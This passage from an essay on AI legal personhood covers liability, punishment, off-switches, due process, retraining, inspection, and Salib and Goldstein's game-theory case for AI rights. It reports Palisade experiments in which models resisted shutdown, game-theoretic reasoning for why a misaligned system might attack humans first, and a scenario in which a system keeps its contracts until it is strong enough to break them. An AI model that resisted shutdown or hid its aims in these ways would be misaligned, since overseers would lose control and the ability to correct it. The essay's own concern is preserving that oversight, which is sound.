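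His conclusion depends on the premise that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their systems. That is plausible for financial losses like the shipping firm's, but less so for physical injuries, where a court may hold the maker of a defective product fully liable. The shared defect is still a realistic worry, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, although they were also communicating with each other.

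### Ten taxi companies and one owner

New York's courts dealt with a business split among several companies long before AI. According to Caddell's summary, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, William Carlton controlled ten companies, each of which owned two taxis and nothing else. Each taxi carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the state minimum. John Walkovszky said that one of the taxis had hit and injured him, and he sued Carlton and all ten companies.

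In 1966 the state's highest court held, by five votes to two, that Walkovszky's complaint did not state a valid claim against Carlton personally. Walkovszky might have been able to treat the ten companies as a single business, but then he could have reached only the companies' assets. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton was really running the business as an individual, for example by moving money in and out of the companies as he pleased. It was not enough that the companies had too little capital or insurance. The majority thought the legislature should decide whether to require more insurance. The courts later accepted an amended complaint.

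Judge Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, objected that the companies were "intentionally undercapitalized for the purpose of avoiding responsibility" for accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to cause. His approach would suit AI-run companies better than the majority's. The majority looked for owners who mixed their own money with their companies' money, which careless people often do. Halyard could keep perfect separate accounts for a thousand companies at almost no cost, so such evidence would rarely exist.

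Courts pierce the corporate veil fairly often, but not reliably enough for a victim to count on it. A 1991 survey of American cases by the law professor Robert Thompson found that judges did so in about 40 percent of them, and less often for victims of accidents and other wrongs than for people who had made contracts with the company. A victim can also sue an owner who ordered the harmful act or carelessly chose the system, and a court can recover money that a company gave away to keep it from creditors. But in each case she has to find out what the owner did.

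Arbel and colleagues think the danger of splitting a business into many companies is limited, because registration and capital cost money and dividing a business makes it run less smoothly. Their example is AT&T, which has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T is rich enough to pay most claims and has to rely on people for much of its paperwork. An owner whose agents can register and run companies has fewer reasons to limit how many it creates. Arbel and colleagues probably have a better answer in wanting judges to have little tolerance for such manipulation and in being willing to consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

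### Capital, insurance, bonds and developer liability

A capital rule works only if owners cannot escape it by splitting their business among several companies. A flat minimum of $3.75 million per company would discourage splitting, because ten companies would need $37.5 million, but it would also exclude most small businesses. If the minimum depends on how much business each company does, as it partly would under Delaware's draft, the owner of ten small companies can meet it with little capital. Zucca proposes adding up the liabilities of all entities under common control. A victim could then collect from the whole group, which goes further than the result in Walkovszky's case. Pooling would not have given Walkovszky much, since the other taxis were apparently mortgaged, but a victim could recover more from trading companies that hold cash.

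The way a regulator calculates the minimum can also defeat its purpose. Insurers in Europe, for example, must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. Suppose the defect that strikes all 100 copies has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in a year and is the only risk. The companies could pass that test with no capital. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would prevent $3 million of harm a year on average, but the capital requirement would stay at zero, so nobody would be rewarded for the work. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

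Compulsory insurance could pay victims in full without tying up $10 million in every company, and it could also make owners careful. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, a policy for the full $10 million would cost about $1 million a year without testing and $200,000 with it, so the owner would gain by spending $300,000 on tests. For this to work, the insurer has to be able to check that the tests took place and were adequate. If it can't, it will charge everyone the same, and victims will be paid but owners will have no added reason to test. A low legal minimum, like the one in Walkovszky's case, does little to compensate victims or make owners careful.

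A shared defect is also difficult for insurers, because an insurer that covered all 100 companies might fail along with them. It would probably limit its coverage or exclude defects in the model. American nuclear operators face a similar risk, and federal law makes all of them pay into a common pool, up to a cap, if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance.

A compensation fund can help people whom insurance does not compensate. *Insurance*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a 1958 New York statute that made car insurers pay into a fund for accident victims who could not collect from the driver. A victim first had to win a judgment against the driver and then ask a court to order payment. Victims of AI systems might be unable to win such a judgment if nobody could establish which system had acted. A fund for them should therefore accept proof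 that some AI agent caused the loss. It should also charge riskier developers more, so that careful developers do not subsidise careless ones.

With a bond, the owner deposits money with a third party, or pays a financial firm to guarantee the amount, before the system starts work. The company cannot spend the money or move it to a sister company. The bond could also outlast a company that exists for only a week. But a $1 million bond has the same weakness as $1 million of capital, since the owner still saves only $80,000 by testing. Bonds are best for harm with a fairly predictable maximum, such as failing to deliver cargo space that a customer has already paid for.

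Making the developer liable for defects is the most direct response to a fault that every copy shares. The developer can test the model before release and usually has more money than the companies that run it. The developer still needs its own capital or insurance, because few could easily pay $1 billion. The rule would also be hard on someone who publishes a model's weights for free and earns nothing from its users, so a legislature might set a lower liability cap for such developers and let the fund cover the rest.

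A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If a state attorney general has trouble getting records, a small shipping firm will probably find it harder. Developers should therefore have to keep test results and incident reports, and if a developer failed to produce them, a court could presume that a defect caused the harm.

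### Punishing something that can be copied

Compensation requires only money, but punishment is supposed to change the offender's behaviour or stop it from offending again. Arbel and colleagues claim that AI agents would respond to penalties, and they support this with an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. The simulation is some evidence that models can reason about penalties they read about, but it doesn't show that fining a company months later would affect the copies of the model running it by then.

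They illustrate the problem of copies with twin sisters, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own property before a court can take it. A judge who wanted to punish one copy of Halyard would have to know whether the copies were indifferent to each other or content as long as one of them succeeded.

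Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, which suggest that the existence of other copies affects how some models respond to being shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The effect was fairly small, and because the models were told both things at once, the experiment does not show how much the lack of other copies mattered. But if a model resists deletion less when other copies survive, threatening to delete one copy will be a weak deterrent.

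A court could instead order every copy of a faulty version out of use until the developer had fixed it. This would prevent further harm, but it would also stop copies that had caused none and inconvenience their customers. The order would work like a product recall, which a regulator can order even though the product is not a legal person.

Fines can also reduce what victims receive. If a company with $1 million owes $10 million in damages and the state takes a $500,000 fine first, the victims get half of what they would have received. A statute on AI entities should therefore pay victims before the state, and aim fines at the developer or owner, whose reaction to losing money is much easier to predict. Chesterman describes holding a synthetic entity responsible as "responsibility without retribution". Punishing Halyard is unlikely to give much satisfaction to people who want to see a wrongdoer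 suffer for what it did.

### Which routes leave victims better off

The table ranks the routes by a victim's chance of being paid, starting with the best.

| Route | Who is liable for harm | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| New company form with full insurance, liability shared across related companies, and a liable developer | The company and its insurer, related companies, and the developer for defects | Better |
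| Protection without personhood | Developers, deployers and users, as now | Same |
| River-like status under the outline statute for Halyard | The developer, for harm from running the system | Same |
| Suit over an injury to the system, or habeas corpus | As now, unless a court moves the system to a custodian with little money | Same, or slightly worse |
| Delaware's draft company form | The company; perhaps its owner, depending on how courts read the capital clause | Probably worse if the owner would otherwise be liable and able to pay |
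| Existing company form | The company, with no general minimum capital; owners and developers for their own wrongs | Worse if the company has few assets |
| Full personality with liabilities but no money, as in the Ganges ruling | The system, possibly instead of the people behind it | Worst |

The ranking assumes that somebody behind the system has money and can be taken to court. If Halyard's developer had gone bankrupt and its user could not be found, the shipping firm would be better off with a claim against a company holding $1 million than with the claims it has today.

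## Working out whether a recognised system can still be stopped, changed and inspected

Insurance can pay a shipping firm for a bad trade, but some harms are too large for any fund, so somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous system before it causes them. Safety also depends on being able to inspect, retrain and delete a system, and to limit how many copies it makes and how much money and computing power it controls. Anyone who seeks a right for Halyard should be able to say which of these acts the right would obstruct.

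### What each route would make harder

Halyard's developer can currently stop, change or inspect it without asking anyone, because it owns the software. A government has less freedom, since a developer can already go to court if an official orders it to destroy its property. Recognition would also let someone object on Halyard's behalf, in some cases against the developer.

| Route | Acts it could make harder | Legal means |
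|---|---|---|
| Suit over a particular injury | Deletion or retraining while the case lasts | Injunction |
| Habeas corpus | The developer's control of the system, including its power to suspend and inspect it | Order moving the system to another custodian |
| River-like status under the outline statute | Deletion | Notice, a delay that a judge orders, and a compulsory stored copy |
| Existing company form | Seizing weights or money, searching records, limiting spending | The company's property rights and constitutional rights |
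| New company form | Much the same, except where the company accepts limits in order to register | The same rights, subject to those limits |
| Protection without personhood | Deletion and some kinds of testing | Action by a regulator, prosecutor or trustee |
| Recognition as a natural person | All of them | Due process and other constitutional claims |

A carelessly worded injunction, such as an order to "preserve Halyard", might stop the developer from suspending a faulty copy or correcting the fault. A safer order would forbid only the destruction of the weights and records and state that the developer may still suspend and repair the system.

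Most constitutional rights restrain governments, not private firms, so a developer that switches off its own system owes it no hearing unless a statute requires one. The Thirteenth Amendment is an exception because it forbids anyone to hold a slave. If a court recognised Halyard as a natural person, the developer could probably no longer own it and would lose the legal basis for everything it now does to the system.

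### The case against giving AI systems rights

Several well-known figures oppose AI rights mainly because they fear losing the ability to shut AI systems down. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Bengio worries that people would no longer be allowed to shut down a system that had rights. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes Harari's picture of companies without humans "lobbying politicians, suing you in court", and Tegmark's view that robot rights "would be the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

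Hoel and Aguirre develop this into a slippery-slope argument that almost any right would help AI systems obtain more, until a "rights monster" had taken power from humans. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) argues that AI systems would gain rights faster than companies did, because people readily see them as human and the systems can argue for their own rights. He adds that rights exist to free their holders from control, so AI rights mean a loss of control.

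That last claim is too broad. A right to ninety days' notice before deletion limits the developer, but it doesn't stop the developer from suspending Halyard immediately. But the slippery slope doesn't depend on that claim. A company run by Halyard might make profits and hire lawyers to contest the rules on AI managers. Its competitors might dismiss their human managers to keep up. After some years, people could have very little influence over the shipping trade, even though no system had broken the law or resisted being switched off.

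Copying makes the problem worse because, as Brakel points out, "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can mass-produce persons. He also expects AI systems with free-speech rights to challenge even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, warns that even partial legal protections would obstruct shutting systems down, testing them, confining them and modifying them against their will. But he also thinks that systems that deserved equality would be seriously oppressed if they received anything less.

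Some evidence suggests that the slope is not very slippery at present. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights. Four states have passed exclusion laws. But the argument is about what happens after AI systems acquire money and a legal voice, and a poll taken beforehand is weak evidence about that.

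Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing them rights would be morally consistent. This would help with the moral objection if anyone could confirm that a design worked, but it would not address machine-run companies, because an agent can lobby a legislature without being conscious.

### How companies acquired constitutional rights

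The history of companies is the best evidence that legal persons can gain rights that nobody planned to give them. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) explains that at the American Founding a business corporation had only the powers in its charter. People thought free speech belonged to human beings by nature, so a corporate right to it made little sense. Courts gradually changed this, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the government could not stop companies from spending their own money to influence elections.

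Corporations gained constitutional rights gradually. The US Supreme Court protected a college's charter under the Constitution in 1819, was treating railway companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment by the 1880s, and struck down a ban on corporate spending in referendums in 1978. No legislature voted for the whole set of rights. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, regard corporate rights as the closest analogy to robot rights. They treat the analogy as a warning because they think robot rights threaten the accountability of the companies behind the machines.

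An AI system that runs a company does not legally "inherit" the company's rights, although Hoel says it does, just as a chief executive does not gain a second right to free speech. But whoever manages a company decides how to use its rights, so the practical effect could be similar. A company run by Halyard could fund political advertisements through a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates. The company could not vote or give money directly to a candidate for federal office. Brakel is therefore wrong, at least about the United States, to say that corporate personhood stops well short of free speech.

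Companies have weaker rights against inspection than people do. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court said in 1950 that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. Corporations also have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a prosecutor can demand an AI-run company's logs even if the logs prove its guilt. If a legislature is choosing between recognising an AI system as a company and recognising it as a natural person, this is a good reason to prefer the company form.

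### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

A speech right could protect a chatbot from government control without anyone recognising it as a person. The mother of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after he killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. According to Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the company argued that the case should be dismissed because its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and because the chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Ehrett quotes the company as arguing in its brief that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers".

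Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025 and let most of the case continue. She said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. She did allow the company to rely on its users' rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision. Schneier notes that OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, in a suit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old.

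If a higher court accepted the argument and a state ordered a developer to retrain a model because of what it told people, the state would have to justify the order as a restriction on speech. An order to suspend Halyard for selling cargo space that didn't exist would be much easier to defend, because fraud has never been protected speech. An exclusion law would make no difference in either case, since the right would belong to the users or the developer.

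### The off-switch and a right to continued existence

Alexander and Simon reply to the critics by taking the case that looks worst for safety, in which a future system is a natural person with a right to continued existence that no state can revoke. They ask whether American law would still allow a mandatory off-switch. They think no current language model qualifies as such a person, and they don't recommend building one that would. A ban on such systems might, in their view, be "plan A", and they offer their paper as plan B.

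They set companies aside too quickly, on the ground that a state has an off-switch because it can dissolve any company it has created. American states usually need legal grounds and a court's approval to dissolve a company against its owners' wishes. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state's attorney general seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, even though she had alleged serious misconduct by its leaders. Dissolving a company also doesn't stop its software. Halyard could keep trading from rented servers after its company was dissolved, unless somebody turned the servers off.

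Alexander and Simon's argument about natural persons is better. Human beings have a right to life and security, and international law obliges states to protect it, including against private killers. A state would have the same duty if the killer were an AI system. Public safety already justifies restricting people who have fundamental rights. Health officials can quarantine them, and judges can commit them to a psychiatric hospital or hold them before trial. Alexander and Simon place suspension in this group because the system can later resume its projects, but deletion is closer to execution.

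They add that digital systems run in clock cycles and so are always pausing, which makes suspension just a longer pause. That is true of the hardware, but after a ten-year suspension Halyard would find its customers gone and its knowledge of the market worthless. Quarantine is acceptable partly because it ends, so a suspension would need regular review. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system, such as Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", might carry out the review, though a judge would then have to decide how far to trust it.

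### Due process for Halyard

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, since he could have a full hearing later and recover any money wrongly withheld. It weighed three factors:

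- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Suppose a statute recognises Halyard as a natural person, allows a public agency to order its emergency suspension, and requires the developer to get the agency's permission before deleting it. The agency's decisions on suspension and deletion are then acts of government, so the test applies.

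| Factor | Emergency suspension | Planned deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Halyard's interest | Time and business lost during the pause | Its whole future existence |
| Risk of a mistake | Fairly high, but a later hearing can correct it | Perhaps lower, but nobody can correct it |
| Government's interest | Stopping harm at once | Mostly the cost and risk of storage |
| Likely result | Suspend first, with a prompt hearing afterwards | Hearing first, with strong evidence required |

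Suppose the agency sees signs that Halyard's copies are selling cargo space that does not exist, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is right. If it is, buyers lose $2 million a day, so waiting two weeks for a hearing would cost them $8.4 million on average. If the agency suspends Halyard at once and is wrong, customers lose $100,000 a day. With a 70 percent chance of error, that averages $980,000 over the same two weeks. A court would not decide a constitutional right by this arithmetic alone, but the difference shows why the hearing can come after the suspension. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1908, when it let Chicago destroy allegedly rotten poultry without a prior hearing and left the owner to sue afterwards if the meat had been good.

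The government's case for the planned deletion is much weaker. Once Halyard is in storage it cannot trade, and keeping its files is cheap. The agency could still have a good reason to allow deletion, for instance if thieves kept trying to steal weights that could help someone attack ports, but it should have to prove that reason first. A 1979 Supreme Court ruling requires Texas to show by clear and convincing evidence that a person meets the conditions for long-term psychiatric commitment, and a court would be unlikely to accept weaker proof before an irreversible deletion.

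The number of copies also affects the third factor. If each of 4,000 copies were entitled to its own half-day hearing, the hearings would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of a judge's working time. The statute should provide one hearing per version, with separate hearings only for copies whose records differ in ways that matter.

### Whether a court would act fast enough

An off-switch that needs a judge's permission in advance would often be useless, because an agent with access to other computers could copy itself in minutes. Even a quick ruling could come too late, such as that of the Vermont judge who heard Seth Brunell's request to stop a ChatGPT update and refused it the same evening. So the law has to authorise the developer or an official to act before a judge rules.

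The opposite problem is a court that acts too fast. Halyard's guardian might persuade a judge to lift a suspension late at night, before the agency's engineers could explain what they had found. A statute could prevent this by letting a judge bring the hearing forward but not restart the system without one. It should also require the hearing within perhaps ten days, because an agency that never had to justify a suspension could leave the system off indefinitely, with much the same effect as deleting it.

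An order must also reach whoever controls the computers. Delaware's draft lets an official suspend an AI-run company at once, but that achieves little if the cloud provider keeps the agent running. Copies in another country would be even harder to stop. They would be just as hard to stop if Halyard had no rights, so this is an argument against letting dangerous systems copy themselves freely rather than against recognition in particular.

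### Retraining and inspection

A law that permits suspending an AI system does not necessarily permit other acts needed for safety. If Halyard is safe only while switched off, its developer will want to retrain it, but if the law treats Halyard as a natural person, it could object that retraining changes who it is. The nearest precedent is *Washington v. Harper* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court let a state prison give a mentally ill inmate antipsychotic drugs against his will, provided that he was dangerous to himself or others and the treatment was in his medical interest. A panel that included people not treating him reviewed the decision.

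Retraining might pass a similar test if it corrected a dangerous fault and the developer kept the old version, but retraining Halyard to earn higher commissions would fail. The inmate's doctors knew roughly what the drugs would do, but a developer may not know what else a round of training will change. It is also hard to say what Halyard's medical interest would be.

Inspection could be the most difficult act. Safety researchers try to learn what a model is planning by reading its internal activity as well as its messages. A person's privilege against self-incrimination covers testimony but not physical evidence such as a blood sample. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in 1966 and suggested that a lie detector test might be protected, because its purpose is to find out what someone believes. Halyard's lawyer could make the same argument about reading Halyard's internal activity.

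The privilege against self-incrimination applies only where the answers might incriminate the person in a criminal case, so it would not block every safety test. The government could also promise not to prosecute Halyard on the basis of what it found, and would lose little by doing so, since punishing a copy achieves very little. Even so, a legislature that wanted to recognise AI systems as natural persons would have to settle the rules for inspection first, because the power to shut a system down is of limited use if nobody may check for signs that it should be used.

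### The argument that rights would make people safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that leaving AI systems without rights is itself dangerous. They consider systems that can plan ahead, have goals their owners do not share, and are powerful enough that they might escape human control. Their argument does not rely on consciousness. A developer will want to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the law will help the developer do so. The system cannot achieve its own goals if it is switched off, so it has a reason to strike first.

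They express this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, "attack" includes permanent shutdown, retraining and total control. The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI system leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

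If humans attack, the system gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst that humans can do.

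Whether a right not to be deleted could solve the problem depends on how much a one-sided attack is worth. Suppose an attack is worth 5,000, and the right forces humans to exploit the system without destroying it, so that the system gets 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no such arrangement works. The system still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, and then the system would attack.

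Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a system would believe the promise, since humans lose whatever the right gives the system. This objection is weaker against a right to storage, which costs the developer very little. But a system in storage achieves none of its goals, so the promise may be worth little to it unless it expects somebody to restart it.

#### What contracts are meant to change

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But humans and a system could make small contracts, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, and a court could make either side pay for breaking one. The system needs property rights to keep what it earns, and it needs the right to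 sue because otherwise its customers could threaten to destroy it.

In the model, each trade earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns at most 5,000 and happens only once. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. This gives both sides a reason to keep trading, even if neither is generous or trusts the other's motives.

They cite evidence that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce can make conflict less attractive to people, but they are weaker evidence about software that can copy itself. Trade also doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

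### Whether the bargain would hold

In the model, trade can make peace worthwhile but not certain. If the system expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 from attacking and nothing from trading, so war remains a stable outcome alongside peace. Suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side. If the system thinks humans will keep trading with probability *p*, it expects 6,000*p* from peace and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking. Peace is better only if *p* is above one half. Trade worth 10,000 would lower the threshold to one in six. Contract rights therefore help most when each side already has some confidence in the other.

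The calculation also depends on trade lasting. If there is a 0.1 percent chance after each trade that the relationship will end for good, each side can expect to earn only 3,000 in total, however long it hopes to continue. The chance must be below 0.06 percent for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace became the better choice, but above 0.06 percent no number of trades would be enough. Halyard might stay below that threshold if it made thousands of trades a day under a stable law, but a system that expected its developer to replace it next spring probably would not.

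#### If one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power. If humans can switch a system off whenever they like, they have no safety reason to bargain with it, and if a system could easily defeat humanity, a court judgment would not restrain it. Their proposal is for the period between these two stages. That period could be long, but nobody will know exactly when it starts, and the law would need to be in force by then.

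Humans would also need to remain useful to the systems. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage. If an AI system's time is worth $1,000 an hour in research, it gains by paying a person $20 to do an hour's filing instead of doing it itself. But if the system could run a second copy of itself to do the same filing with $5 of computing power, it would have no reason to hire anyone. So the argument works best while computing power is scarce and expensive.

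#### If the system need not keep its bargains

A contract changes behaviour only if a court can take something from whoever breaks it. If Halyard could take payment for cargo space and move the money out of the court's reach, the small trade would be a prisoner's dilemma too. Legislators would have to add deposits or insurance to contract rights for the model's figures to apply.

Humans might also break the bargain. In the model, humanity is a single player, but in practice a developer who secretly deletes a system keeps the savings and shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else. A new legislature could also repeal the rights. A system that reasons as the model assumes would notice both dangers.

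This also affects the proposal by Alexander and Simon, who argue that a system with rights might cooperate with the off-switch. On Salib and Goldstein's figures, a system that expects a payoff of 3,000 from a peaceful future and 1,000 from a fight should accept suspension if it thinks the chance of restarting is better than one in three. A safe system that officials had suspended by mistake could reasonably believe that, but a dangerous one would expect the review to confirm the danger, and so would have the least reason to comply. Rights may make mistaken suspensions easier to resolve, but the off-switch still has to work on a system that resists it.

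#### If lawful resources make it more dangerous

Arbel and colleagues treat an AI system's need for money and computing power as a way to control it, because a court can confiscate what an AI-run company owns. But every profitable contract loosens a limit on what the system can do. If Halyard controlled $1 million and doubled it every year, it would have more than $1 billion after ten years. It could then afford its own data centres, and its assets would be much harder to confiscate.

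A misaligned system could keep every contract until it was strong enough to break them. Until then, its trading record would look the same as an honest system's. A system without rights could also reach that position, by stealing money or working through a human accomplice, but theft gives the authorities a reason to intervene early that lawful income does not.

A legislature that wanted to try the bargain could start by capping the money and computing power that related AI-run companies may control together, and raise the cap only after inspection. A human owner could hold any profits above the cap. This would weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein rely on, because a system has less to gain from peace if it can keep only part of what it earns. That is probably acceptable for a first trial, since the legislature can raise a cap later much more easily than it can recover a fortune from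 a system that has learned to defend it.
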